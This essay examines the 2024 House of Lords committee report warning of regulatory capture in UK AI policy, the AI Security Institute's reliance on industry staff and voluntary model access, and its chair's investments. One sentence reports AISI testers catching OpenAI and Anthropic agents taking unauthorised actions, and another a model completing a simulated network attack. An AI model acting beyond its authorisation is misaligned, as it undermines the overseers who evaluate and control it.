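# The House of Lords warning of regulatory capture in UK AI policy (2024)

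## The Lords inquiry and the government bodies it examined

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) is a report to the UK Parliament on the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It mostly covers markets, security, copyright and regulation, with a few pages on the government's own dealings with the AI industry. Ministers and officials needed outside experts to help them understand AI, and many of those experts came from the companies that build it or had invested in them. The committee concluded that the risk of regulatory capture, where policy serves the companies instead of the public, was "real and growing". It called for stronger checks on how the government makes AI policy and more openness about the private interests of the people the government appoints to lead that work.

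### What a Lords committee can do

The House of Lords is the unelected upper chamber of Parliament. It appoints select committees of its members to investigate particular subjects. These committees invite written evidence, question witnesses in public and publish reports with recommendations. This committee covers "the media, digital and the creative industries", and the House reappoints it each session.

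A Lords committee's power over the government is mostly the power to embarrass it. It cannot change the law, block an appointment or oblige ministers to accept its recommendations. The government does have two months to respond to a committee's report (Antoniou, 2024, *The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes its report*), and the reply normally addresses each recommendation in turn. A committee can also put people on the record during an inquiry. In this one, members questioned the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, and published an exchange of letters with the Permanent Secretary, the senior civil servant who runs a department, at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was then responsible for AI policy.

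The inquiry opened in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Baroness Stowell of Beeston, a Conservative peer, chaired the inquiry, which examined the work of a Conservative government. The committee set out to look three years ahead and to use large language models, which generate text, as a manageable case study of generative AI. It heard 41 expert witnesses and reviewed over 900 pages of written evidence. It also held roundtables, hosted by the software firm Intuit, with small and medium-sized businesses, and visited Google and UCL Business, which commercialises University College London's research. Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, was its specialist adviser.

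Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all submitted written evidence, so the committee also depended on industry for some of its information. It acknowledged this difficulty, at least on whether developers should let anyone download their models, writing that the arguments it heard came partly from the "particular interests" of those making them.

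### Regulatory capture and conflict of interest

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or policy come to serve the firms concerned instead of the public. It can happen unintentionally, because officials who hear from only one part of an industry can adopt that part's view of a problem.

A conflict of interest is a private interest that affects how someone does a public job (an actual conflict), could affect it (a potential conflict), or looks as if it might (a perceived conflict). British official practice covers all three. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, a register for the chair of the government's AI institute, describes an agreement covering "any actual, potential or perceived" interests that may clash with the chair's duties.

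Regulatory capture and conflicts of interest can each occur without the other. An official who owns shares in a lift manufacturer has a conflict of interest when writing a safety standard for lifts, but there is no capture if the standard serves the public and does not favour the manufacturer. Capture can occur without a conflict of interest if an official who owns no shares, but learned everything about lifts from the largest manufacturer's engineers, writes a standard in good faith that only that manufacturer can afford to meet. A rule that officials must sell their shares would not prevent this kind of capture, so the committee made separate recommendations on policymaking and on individuals' interests.

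### From taskforce to institute

The body that drew most of the committee's attention has had four names in under two years. It began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in March 2023 to build British capability in foundation models, large AI models that developers can adapt to many different tasks. In April the government committed £100 million to it. The taskforce's aims at that stage were largely industrial: to speed up the country's progress, to "ensure sovereign capabilities" (ones Britain would control for itself) and to encourage people to adopt safe models.

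In June 2023 DSIT named Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur and investor, as chair of the Foundation Model Taskforce. His holdings in AI companies later became the committee's main example of a conflict of interest. The chair had more authority than an ordinary adviser because ministers modelled the taskforce on the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce and gave it the same "agility and delegated authority" (UK government, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*) so that he could make decisions quickly.

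The body's purpose then narrowed. In September 2023 the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce to acknowledge its role in evaluating risk from the most capable models. On 26 October the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that it would become a permanent AI Safety Institute (AISI), and the government confirmed this at the international AI Safety Summit it hosted a few days later. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), a letter to Baroness Stowell, the then science secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote that the mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The older tasks of strengthening British industry and getting AI into public services stayed with DSIT.

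Meanwhile, the government disbanded two advisory bodies with wider remits, the AI Council in July and the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in September. The committee set these events out as a timeline and interpreted them as a shift from balancing innovation against risk to focusing primarily on safety. Its witnesses disagreed. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, thought the government had gone into a "tunnel of safety and security risks". The Open Data Institute, a non-profit organisation, argued that large technology firms had done much to shape the summit's narrow view of risk. Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, replied that the work remained balanced whatever the public rhetoric, and Hogarth defended dealing with the urgent national security problems before turning to the opportunities. Viscount Camrose conceded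 only that the "tone" had veered, and said that ministers had closed the advisory bodies because they needed more agility.

The timeline is better evidence of the government's focus than of its spending. AISI was to receive about £400 million up to the end of the decade. In March and November 2023, the government promised a total of £1.4 billion for computing facilities, which the committee welcomed as help for researchers and businesses.

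The institute took its latest name, the AI Security Institute, in February 2025, under a Labour government. Peter Kyle (2025), then science secretary, told the chair of a House of Commons committee in *Letter AI Security Institute* that the name better reflected the focus on risks with security implications. His examples were the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, and commit fraud and child sexual abuse.

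The body has never been a regulator under any of its names. Donelan told Baroness Stowell that it would "not determine government regulation", though its research would inform the people who do, and in May 2026 it still had no regulatory power, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI therefore cannot write a rule that favours one company over another, which limits what capture could mean here. It can still influence which dangers ministers take seriously and what counts as a good test of a model, and any later rules are likely to build on both.

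### Who is responsible for it now

DSIT no longer exists. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, split its functions between other departments. The UK government's fact sheet on the reorganisation, *Machinery of Government changes*, lists AISI among the responsibilities that moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. The government's page for the institute, *AI Security Institute*, now also describes it as part of the Cabinet Office. More exactly, responsibility went to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which combines the prime minister's staff with the core of the Cabinet Office. At the end of November 2026, the page on AISI's own website carrying its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) still gave DSIT as the parent department.

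Hogarth probably still chairs the AI Security Institute, but the official confirmation predates the appointment of a vice-chair in September 2026. Hogarth's last listed term, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's register, ended on 9 December 2025. The institute's *About* page still named Hogarth as chair in June 2026, so the government had evidently extended the appointment. In August, Henry de Zoete became director, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported. De Zoete, a start-up founder and long-standing government adviser who helped to set up the institute, replaced an interim director on loan from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. In September the Cabinet Office made Jade Leung, until then the institute's chief technology officer, vice-chair. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the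 AI Security Institute* (2026), does not name the chair.

Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs a new AI Taskforce in the same office, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. The taskforce directs the government's AI strategy and promotes the use of AI in public services. Despite its similar name, it did not develop from the 2023 taskforce, and it is separate from AISI.

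This affects the committee's recommendations in practice, because DSIT's Permanent Secretary agreed with Hogarth how to manage his conflicts of interest as chair, and DSIT published the register. Both jobs presumably now fall to the Cabinet Office.

### Why the government hired from industry

Donelan's letter gave the case for having a body like this. AI developers do their own safety research, but to no common standard. Some tests touch on national security and need secret knowledge that only a government has. Donelan also argued that ministers could not make good policy unless governments understood the technology better than they did in 2023.

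That work required people who had built or tested very large models, and the civil service had few of them. Universities could not easily supply them because they could not afford the computing for much research on large language models. Moez Draief, managing director of the AI company Mozilla.ai, told the committee that the skills people gain on commercial models are often the ones most needed for AI safety. Hogarth and McLean both pressed for closer links with industry, including staff exchanges, and the committee agreed that the government should encourage them.

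By April 2024, when the government replied to the committee, the institute had 30 technical experts with a combined 168 years of frontier AI experience. That was an average of between five and six years each, still far more than a department could have found among its own officials. The AI Security Institute says its technical staff has since grown to more than 100, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before joining the government. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

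Most of these people took a pay cut to join. Staff below senior leadership could earn up to £145,000 a year in May 2026, The Star reported, and many had given up packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. Some called the job a government "tour of duty". When it ends, the obvious employers are the companies whose models they have been testing.

AISI depends on the companies for access to their models as well as for staff. It tests leading models before their release, but it has no regulatory power, so it relies on the developers' cooperation. Accounts differ on how much they show it. The AI Security Institute advertises "privileged access to their development approaches", while The Star reported that its researchers get no information about how companies train and create their top models. Perhaps the access varies between companies. Relying on their cooperation gives the institute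 a reason to stay on good terms with the firms it examines, even if its chair sells shares.

### The rest of the committee's conclusions

The committee warned of capture in a report that broadly supported the government's approach to AI, which left existing regulators to apply a set of general principles in their own sectors. It thought wide-ranging legislation on large language models premature. Its main complaint was that policy had moved "too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety" and was neglecting commercial opportunity and nearer risks. It wanted ministers to make market competition an explicit aim, to stop technology firms from using copyrighted work without permission, and to appoint ethicists and social scientists to advise AISI alongside the security experts. The committee called fears about human extinction exaggerated, but it did not dismiss severe harm and asked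 for mandatory safety tests of the riskiest models. It defined a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths in the UK and tens of billions in financial damage, and thought one unlikely within three years but impossible to rule out. It wrote that it "would be naïve" to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms in the meantime.

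## Regulatory capture: the committee's argument and the government's reply

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee argued that officials who lack technical knowledge come to depend on "a narrow pool of private sector expertise" when they write policy and standards. Companies also lobby, and officials can fall into groupthink, where one view dominates because nobody systematically challenges it. Any of these could lead to regulatory capture, in which rules favour a few companies over the public, for example by keeping new competitors out. If the government made every developer pass a safety test costing £5 million, OpenAI could easily pay, but a start-up might have to give up. The committee aimed its main recommendation at "inadvertent" capture of this kind.

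### How well the evidence supports the argument

The committee's claim that the government lacked technical knowledge is the best-supported part of its argument. Its sources for the claim, Ian Hogarth and Dame Angela McLean, both worked for the government, and ministers in effect conceded the point by recruiting from industry.

The evidence that dependence turns into influence is weaker. The committee cited a press report that large technology companies were funding the salaries of US congressional staff who worked on AI policy. It also cited two new industry groups, the Frontier Model Forum (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic) and the AI Alliance (backed by Meta and IBM). The press report is not about Britain, and the industry groups show only that companies were organising to be heard, not that they influenced British officials. On groupthink, the committee cited a parliamentary follow-up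 to the Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq war. This is a fair reminder that British officials can fail to challenge each other, but it did not concern AI.

The committee gave no example of a British AI rule that favoured incumbents. It could hardly have done so, because the government had chosen to leave AI to existing regulators and there was no law on large language models. The phrase "real and growing" is therefore best read as a forecast. But the government's reliance on outside experts was growing, and the committee gave a plausible account of how that could lead to capture.

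### The witnesses' own interests

Many of those who warned the committee about large AI companies had a commercial interest in the issue. The industry was divided between developers of closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, and supporters of open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The most advanced models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, were closed. Strict safety rules would probably be harder on open models, because a developer cannot easily recall a model once people have downloaded it.

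Andreessen Horowitz, which warned of a "government-protected cartel" built on "speculative claims of AI risk", invests in AI start-ups, including developers of open models. OpenUK represents the open technology sector. Ben Brooks, speaking for Stability AI, which released open models, asked the government to make "open innovation and competition in AI an explicit policy objective". The committee then recommended that the government "should make market competition an explicit policy objective". It left out the reference to openness and added that it did not want ministers to back open models at the expense of closed ones. The committee was worried about reliance on industry, but it still appears to have taken a central recommendation from a company that stood to benefit.

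Microsoft and Google, on the other side, also had interests at stake. They told the committee that they generally supported open technology but that powerful open models needed more guardrails, which would have restrained their competitors.

Neil Lawrence's warning of "a very serious danger of regulatory capture" is harder to discount, because he holds a Cambridge professorship named after DeepMind and any loyalty to the company would have discouraged him from giving it. The committee also quoted the Open Markets Institute, which doesn't sell AI models but campaigns against monopolies and already had a settled view of large companies.

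Small developers have an interest in the matter, but they may still be right. They would be the first to suffer from a barrier to entry, so they are likely to notice one early. Their evidence is a good reason to check how new rules affect competition, but it only weakly supports the claim that capture had already begun.

Baroness Stowell told the Lords in November 2024 that AI had been the subject of "quite a significant power struggle", according to Hansard's record of the debate, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). She said the committee had needed to watch where warnings were coming from so that it was not led into allowing a concentration of power. She did not mention the opposite danger, that supporters of open models might talk the committee out of rules the public needed. Leaving out necessary rules can serve private interests,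 as can adding burdensome ones.

### Whether warnings of catastrophe help incumbents

The committee reported a concern that people focused on catastrophic risk were dominating the AI safety debate, and that many of them had developed the models. Critics said this focus distracted from copyright infringement, bias and unreliable output. The Open Markets Institute suggested that incumbents might use "far-off, improbable risks" to distract policymakers.

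Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat peer, argued for taking these risks seriously in the November debate, although he did not discuss capture. He feared that humans could lose control of AI systems more intelligent than themselves, and argued that even a small chance of this justified action because there would be no second attempt. He complained that the committee had given the subject seven of its report's 259 paragraphs. He relied mainly on Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field and Nobel laureate, who had resigned from Google to speak freely about the danger.

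Hinton left an incumbent company in order to give these warnings, so he is a good counterexample to the idea that they are just a commercial tactic. We can infer little from his example about the companies' own motives, but even if those motives are commercial, the danger could still be real.

Whether safety rules help incumbents depends largely on who has to follow them. A test that applies only to the most capable models mostly burdens the leading companies. Stowell asked the government to limit any new tests to "the largest and riskiest models" for this reason. The committee had recommended mandatory tests for such models, so it evidently did not think incumbents had made up the danger.

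Since then, "speculative" has become a poor description of the risk, at least for cyber-attacks. In April 2026, AISI reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model was the first to complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Former employees of frontier labs hold senior posts at AISI, but the result came from a government test, not a company's warning about its own product. It is evidence of a serious near-term danger, though not of the one that worried Strasburger most, human extinction.

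### What the committee proposed

During the inquiry, the committee asked Viscount Camrose what DSIT was doing to prevent capture. He talked about removing barriers to innovation for smaller companies and did not suggest any stronger governance measures. The committee wanted DSIT and regulators to adopt checks on their internal policy work, their dealings with industry and their decisions to commission outside advice. The table lists these proposals, along with weaknesses that the committee did not discuss.

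| Proposal | Intended effect | A likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Make market competition an explicit policy objective | Officials consider new and smaller companies whenever they make AI policy | Ministers can say that they already do this |
| Measure how new policies and standards affect competition | Officials notice when a rule raises barriers to entry | The measure would not detect capture that leaves rules too weak |
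| Use red teaming (attacking a plan as an opponent would), systematic challenge and outside critique | Someone questions the prevailing view before it becomes policy | The critics may come from the same small group of experts |
| Give officials more technical training | Officials depend less on companies' explanations | Technical knowledge goes out of date quickly |
| Publish proposed technical standards and benchmarks for consultation | People outside the usual circle can object in time | Large companies have the most staff to write responses |

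Outside critique is probably the most important proposal because it most directly addresses the narrow pool of advice. It would help only if the government deliberately looked for critics outside the AI industry.

### The exchange with ministers

The government first told the media that it did "not accept" the committee's findings. Its formal response in April 2024 was friendlier but barely addressed capture. Donelan (2024) gave one answer to seven of the committee's conclusions and recommendations, which covered open models, competition, capture and conflicts of interest. Three sentences concerned the integrity of the government's work. She wrote that everyone joining AISI's research unit had to declare conflicts of interest, and that the department managed these through a process agreed with its Permanent Secretary.

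The government's reply did not address the committee's concern. The declarations covered only one unit, leaving out DSIT's other policy officials and the outside advice the department commissioned. A declaration of shareholdings also would not show whether everyone advising on a policy had learned the subject at the same few companies.

Stowell (2024) made much the same objection on 2 May, writing that she was disappointed that the government had made no public commitment to stronger governance measures, which needed to "go beyond declaring interests". She again asked the government to build competition into the design and review of policies and standards, with structured criticism from inside and outside government. She warned that even an unfounded impression of closeness between policymakers and technology leaders could do lasting damage to public trust.

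Two weeks later, Donelan (2024) replied that promoting competition was already a core objective of the government's Plan for Digital Regulation. She said the government would consider whether new measures would unduly reduce competition before legislating on AI. This came close to accepting the committee's proposed objective, but Donelan offered no way of measuring the effect on competition and no outside check on the government's judgement.

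Donelan responded to the concern about reliance on outsiders by writing that the government had brought technical expertise in-house "without compromising our impartiality". She cited AISI's researchers and engineers, who had experience from leading AI companies. Hiring them reduced officials' ignorance, and permanent staff are easier to hold to public duties than outside advisers. But these recruits came from the same narrow pool that had worried the committee, and Donelan did not explain how the department tested their assumptions.

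Donelan also wrote that AISI "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". This was true but a weak answer. The committee had asked for safeguards in DSIT, which made AI policy and housed AISI, and had named AISI in its executive summary. In the same paragraph of her reply, Donelan promised that AISI would provide "foundational insights to our governance regime", so its work could well shape later rules. If AISI designed its tests around closed models, which developers can monitor on their own servers, and Parliament later made those tests compulsory, developers of open models would face a rule that suited their competitors, even though AISI had no power to regulate them.

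By November the new Labour government was planning something similar. Lord Vallance, then a minister at DSIT, told the Lords that the government would introduce binding requirements for the few companies developing the most advanced models. The legislation would build on AISI's work and put the institute on a statutory footing.

Several peers raised capture in that debate. Lord Kamall warned that large companies might lobby for regulations that benefited them and disadvantaged others. Baroness Wheatcroft said that avoiding capture while regulating proportionately was one of the committee's two most important recommendations. Stowell urged the government to avoid capture by established technology companies, saying it would be "constantly playing catch-up" on AI and would need outside expertise. Vallance did not mention capture in his reply. On competition, he pointed to the Digital Markets,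 Competition and Consumers Act, passed in May 2024, which gave the Competition and Markets Authority more powers over digital markets.

Competition law is a poor substitute for the committee's proposals. The Competition and Markets Authority can use its new powers against companies with substantial and entrenched market power, but capture concerns how officials write rules. If the government adopted a standard that only one company could meet, that company might dominate the market without breaking any competition law.

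When Stowell spoke in November, she could cite one relevant improvement, which was that DSIT had published senior figures' conflicts of interest, as the committee had separately requested. Vallance promised extensive consultation on the planned AI bill, which overlapped slightly with the proposal to consult on technical standards. Neither Vallance in his speech nor Donelan in her answers on capture committed to competition metrics, red teaming or outside critique. Ministers had three chances to say they would adopt these measures and did not, though officials may have adopted some later or without announcing it.

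### AISI's dependence on voluntary access

In the November debate, Vallance also defended AISI's reliance on companies to share their unreleased models voluntarily. He called this arrangement "the correct one" because it had made large companies want to work with the institute.

AISI needs the companies' goodwill, but it does not seem to have been lenient with them, at least in public. The Next Web reported that in August 2026 AISI's testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory.

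The weakness of the arrangement became clear on 1 September, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a restricted group of approved partners without first giving it to AISI. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a major model had launched without going to the institute first, and that comparable American organisations had received access. AISI had helped test the previous version, Mythos 5, before its launch in June, according to Anthropic's account in Quartz (2026).

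Anthropic did not explain the decision directly. Its announcement said that the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that the company was working with the US government to expand access, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). A likelier reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US officials had tested them. A British official confirmed this, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), and AISI's director acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. Anthropic declined to comment.

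The reports do not establish that the White House made its request before Mythos 5.1 came out. A senior US official said the policy applied to every new frontier model, yet AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before it was released, in the same week as Mythos 5.1. Perhaps US officials had already finished with Astra. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two refusals by Anthropic within a month, but the other reports name only Mythos 5.1.

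The White House had dropped its request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said he was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models. But he cautioned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

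This was not a clear case of regulatory capture, because the pressure seems to have come from a foreign government and no British rule changed to suit a company. But it did show how little leverage Britain had. The Cabinet Office did not criticise Anthropic and stressed that AISI was still collaborating with it. That may have been ordinary diplomacy, but an institute worried about losing access to the next model would also have had good reason to want that response.

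Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. The committee had asked for mandatory tests of the riskiest models two and a half years earlier. A legal duty would make AISI less dependent on companies' goodwill, although Britain would still struggle to enforce it if the US government told an American company not to comply. The duty could also become a barrier to entry if Parliament applied it to too many developers, so mandatory testing would strengthen the case for the competition checks that ministers had declined to promise.

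## Conflicts of interest: the investments of the AI Safety Institute's chair

The committee also worried that people shaping AI policy might own stakes in AI companies, a problem that competition checks would not address. Its example was AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, who had invested in several AI companies before he took charge of the original taskforce in June 2023.

A conflict of interest was especially awkward in that job because the taskforce was supposed to be independent of AI companies. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that a "neutral third party" had to develop tests for dangerous capabilities, or the companies would be "marking their own homework". A chair who owned shares in Anthropic would have had a financial interest in how Anthropic performed on those tests.

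### What Hogarth and his department told the committee

DSIT announced at the time of the appointment that Hogarth would sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. In a statement that the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee later quoted, the department said it was putting mitigations in place "with effect from the start of his role".

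At the inquiry's first public hearing, on 12 September 2023, Baroness Stowell asked Hogarth about conflicts of interest, which she said were inevitable when the government brought in someone like him and simply needed managing (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He replied that his investments had been his biggest worry about taking the job. He and Sarah Munby, DSIT's Permanent Secretary, had gone through all of them, identified those within the taskforce's scope and agreed mitigations such as divestment. He called this "reasonably expensive" and said there was "some definite lunacy" in giving up valuable shares to do unpaid work.

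Stowell had asked in particular about the business that was "still investing in new technologies", presumably Plural, the investment firm where Hogarth is a partner. Hogarth's answer covered only his own investments. She suggested that DSIT publish the steps it had taken, to protect him as much as anyone else. Hogarth welcomed the idea but saw reason to wait until the sales were complete, because the companies were commercial organisations.

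Ben Brooks of Stability AI, another witness that afternoon, said that his company "particularly" welcomed Hogarth's appointment. Hogarth owned shares in Stability AI, which DSIT disclosed 13 months later. Brooks may well have welcomed the appointment for other reasons, but anyone who didn't know about the shares could not consider them when weighing his remark.

Stowell wrote to Munby ten days after the hearing to ask for more information. In a reply of 19 October, Munby (2023) said that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement of the mitigations, but that it was "commercially sensitive" and would stay private. According to the summary she offered instead, she and Hogarth had examined his direct and indirect holdings and were "putting in place" a mitigation for each, depending on the type of business and the type of holding. The department would keep checking as the taskforce's work changed.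 Munby also offered to meet Stowell.

Munby had a reasonable case for keeping some of this private. Buyers can press for a discount if they know someone has to sell, and private companies often restrict what their shareholders may reveal. This would justify withholding names and prices until the sales were complete, but it does not explain why DSIT could not say that Hogarth would stay out of certain purchasing decisions, which would have given buyers no information about the sales. Munby's wording also implies that some mitigations were still unfinished four months after Hogarth started.

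Stowell wrote to Munby again on 30 November, according to the list of correspondence in the UK Parliament's *Large language models* (2023). The committee also discussed the matter with Munby in private.

### What the committee concluded

The committee commended Hogarth's commitment to public service, which it acknowledged had cost him money and brought him heavier scrutiny. It said it was "reassured by the seriousness with which Government treats these issues" and that there was "no suggestion of a link" between his investments, his appointment and the later shift in government policy towards AI safety.

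These assurances are limited. The committee did not say that the mitigations were adequate, and it relied partly on a private conversation that nobody outside could check. "No suggestion" means only that the committee was not alleging a link, not that it had investigated and ruled one out.

The committee complained that DSIT had set no deadline for confirming publicly that the mitigations were complete, and had released too little information about the kinds of mitigation it was using. It thought that even a perceived conflict could undermine confidence in the government's work on AI, and that this would matter more as the government brought in more private sector experts. More openness at the start would also help appointees answer questions about their finances.

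The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee therefore recommended "greater transparency measures for high-profile roles in AI". These should include:

- further high-level information about the types of mitigation being arranged
- a public statement within six months of appointment confirming that the mitigations were complete.

This request was modest, and the government could probably have met it with two sentences saying that the chair had sold every holding within the taskforce's scope and would take no part in buying from companies he had invested in. It did not have to name companies or reveal how much anyone's shares were worth.

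Hogarth's six months had ended in December 2023, before the committee published its report, so the deadline could only help with later appointments. In its April 2024 reply, the government did not promise to publish anything.

### What the government eventually published

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology first published Hogarth's declaration on 18 October 2024. That was 16 months after his appointment and more than eight months after the committee's report.

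The committee may not have been the immediate cause. On 12 September 2024, someone made a freedom of information request for the declarations of two other people with DSIT roles, Saul Klein and Matt Clifford. Clifford, a technology investor, sat on AISI's advisory board and had just led a review of AI policy for the government. DSIT said in its *Response* (2024), dated 10 October, that it had published Clifford's declaration that day because of the "wider public interest". It opened a public collection of registers on 14 October and added Hogarth's on 18 October. The order of events suggests that the request had at least as much influence as the committee, though the change of government in July may also have helped.

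The declaration was more detailed than the committee had asked for. It named four companies whose work fell directly within the taskforce's scope. It also named Faculty, whose shares Hogarth sold even though DSIT had not judged the company to be in scope.

| Company | Business | In scope? | What Hogarth did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier lab that develops the Claude models | Yes | Sold his shares |
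| Conjecture | AI safety start-up | Yes | Sold his shares |
| Lakera | Security software for AI applications | Yes | Sold his shares |
| Stability AI | Image generators and other open models | Yes | Kept his shares but arranged to receive no personal gain |
| Faculty | AI consultancy | No | Sold his shares |

Hogarth sold the shares at their value in June 2023, when he became chair. If a holding was worth £100,000 then and £150,000 when he found a buyer, he would receive £100,000. This was a sensible way to deal with the delay, because he could not profit from anything that happened after he took the job, including his own decisions. However, the companies were private and had no daily share price, and DSIT did not disclose who valued the shares, who bought them or when they were sold.

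The rule seems to have cost Hogarth a lot of money. Kornaraki (2026), in *Πούλησε τις μετοχές της Anthropic και έχασε τουλάχιστον 10 εκατ. δολάρια*, a HuffPost Greece article published just after Anthropic's shares began trading, put his loss on Anthropic at $10 million or more. Most of this must be profit he missed, since he was an early investor. The figure also suggests how large the conflict would have become. The Cabinet Office's restraint over Mythos 5.1 would have looked much worse if AISI's chair had owned $10 million of Anthropic shares.

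The arrangement for Stability AI is less clear because DSIT published no explanation. Hogarth may not have been able to find a buyer, or may have promised any proceeds to someone else. Giving up the gain removes his financial motive to favour the company, but there is still an appearance of a conflict because he owns part of a business within AISI's scope.

Hogarth also agreed to recuse himself from procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to pass non-public information from his government work to his outside interests. The recusal covers what AISI buys but does not mention which models it tests or how it reports the results, the decisions that could most help or harm an AI company. The divestments mostly make up for this, at least for the shares he owned personally.

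### His continuing work as an investor

Plural posed a harder problem because Hogarth remained a general partner there while chairing AISI. He agreed to take no part in decisions to buy or sell Plural's stakes in companies directly within AISI's scope. He also agreed to have no direct economic interest in those companies, except as a minority passive investor in a pooled fund. He could therefore still profit from an AI company if a fund he had invested in owned part of it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology did not name the Plural investments affected by these limits.

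Hogarth's promise about information would be difficult to check. An investor who learns which AI risks worry the government could guess which safety products it will want, and Hogarth cannot forget what he knows when he works at Plural. He can stay out of particular deals, but he will still have a better general sense than his competitors of where the market is heading. Only leaving Plural would have solved the problem completely, and that is a lot to ask of someone in an unpaid, part-time post.

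Much also depends on which interests DSIT counted as in scope. Hogarth's listed directorships include Unitary, which uses AI to moderate online content, and Oriole Networks, which develops optical networks for AI data centres. Neither company builds frontier models, and AISI does not decide how much the government spends on data centres, so it was reasonable to let him stay on their boards. But DSIT and Hogarth decided in private which interests were in scope. The declaration states that he has other financial interests outside AISI's scope but does not list them all, so outsiders can't judge whether that decision was right.

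### Whether this met the recommendation

DSIT gave the public more detail than the committee wanted, but far too late. The declaration does not explicitly state that every mitigation is complete, although it describes the sales in the past tense.

According to Hansard, Stowell said in the Lords debate of November 2024 that publishing the conflicts of "key senior figures" had set "a really good example to everyone else", but she did not mention the six-month deadline.

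The government does not seem to have adopted that deadline as a general rule. In a later answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund*, a minister said that the managing partner of a government programme that invests in AI was recused from decisions involving real or perceived conflicts, and that DSIT's Permanent Secretary had agreed the details. This is close to what Munby told the committee in 2023. Ministers can be more forthcoming under pressure. Within weeks of Clifford taking a job at Anthropic in 2026, the science minister, McDonald (2026), listed the resulting mitigations in a letter to a Commons committee.

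By January 2026, Hogarth's register of interests was also out of date. DSIT had last updated it in February 2025, and it did not cover his latest term.

### The interests of other AISI staff

Hogarth's declaration is public because a minister appointed him directly. The registers that DSIT (2024) opened that October cover such appointees and the members of its boards and committees, but have no category for ordinary employees, such as the scientists who test the models. AISI's chief scientist and research director have worked at frontier labs, which commonly pay staff partly in shares, but the public cannot look up whether either still has any. There is no evidence that they have an unmanaged conflict.

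AISI's researchers do have to declare their conflicts to the government, as Donelan (2024) told the committee. The Civil Service Management Code also requires them, like other civil servants, to declare shares whose value they could increase through their official position. They must follow their department's instructions about keeping or selling those shares, and stay out of decisions that could affect the value of their investments. So the government could tell an AISI researcher to sell shares in OpenAI. It does not appear to have said how many researchers own shares in the companies they test, or how often it has told them to sell.

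A freedom of information request would probably not reveal much more. In its 2024 response to one about Clifford and Klein, DSIT withheld the value of shareholdings and the names of officials below the senior civil service, treating both as personal data. It also said it had no total for the conflicts it had identified in Clifford's case.

DSIT has treated advisers inconsistently. Its *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* covers his seat on AISI's advisory board. But according to Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, DSIT did not answer when journalists asked in 2023 whether Paul Christiano, another member of the board, still had a financial interest in his former employer, OpenAI. The article is hostile to the taskforce and doesn't show that Christiano had such an interest, but DSIT could have settled the matter with a short reply.

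Other public registers go further in some respects. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, publishes the interests of its programme directors as well as its board. However, ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026) leaves out personal shareholdings, which staff have "disclosed but not published". DSIT's *Register of interests for the Departmental Board in 2024/25* has a heading for private shareholdings but covers only the department's most senior people. A register for AISI would need to cover senior technical staff and include their shareholdings.

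### Privacy, recruitment and openness

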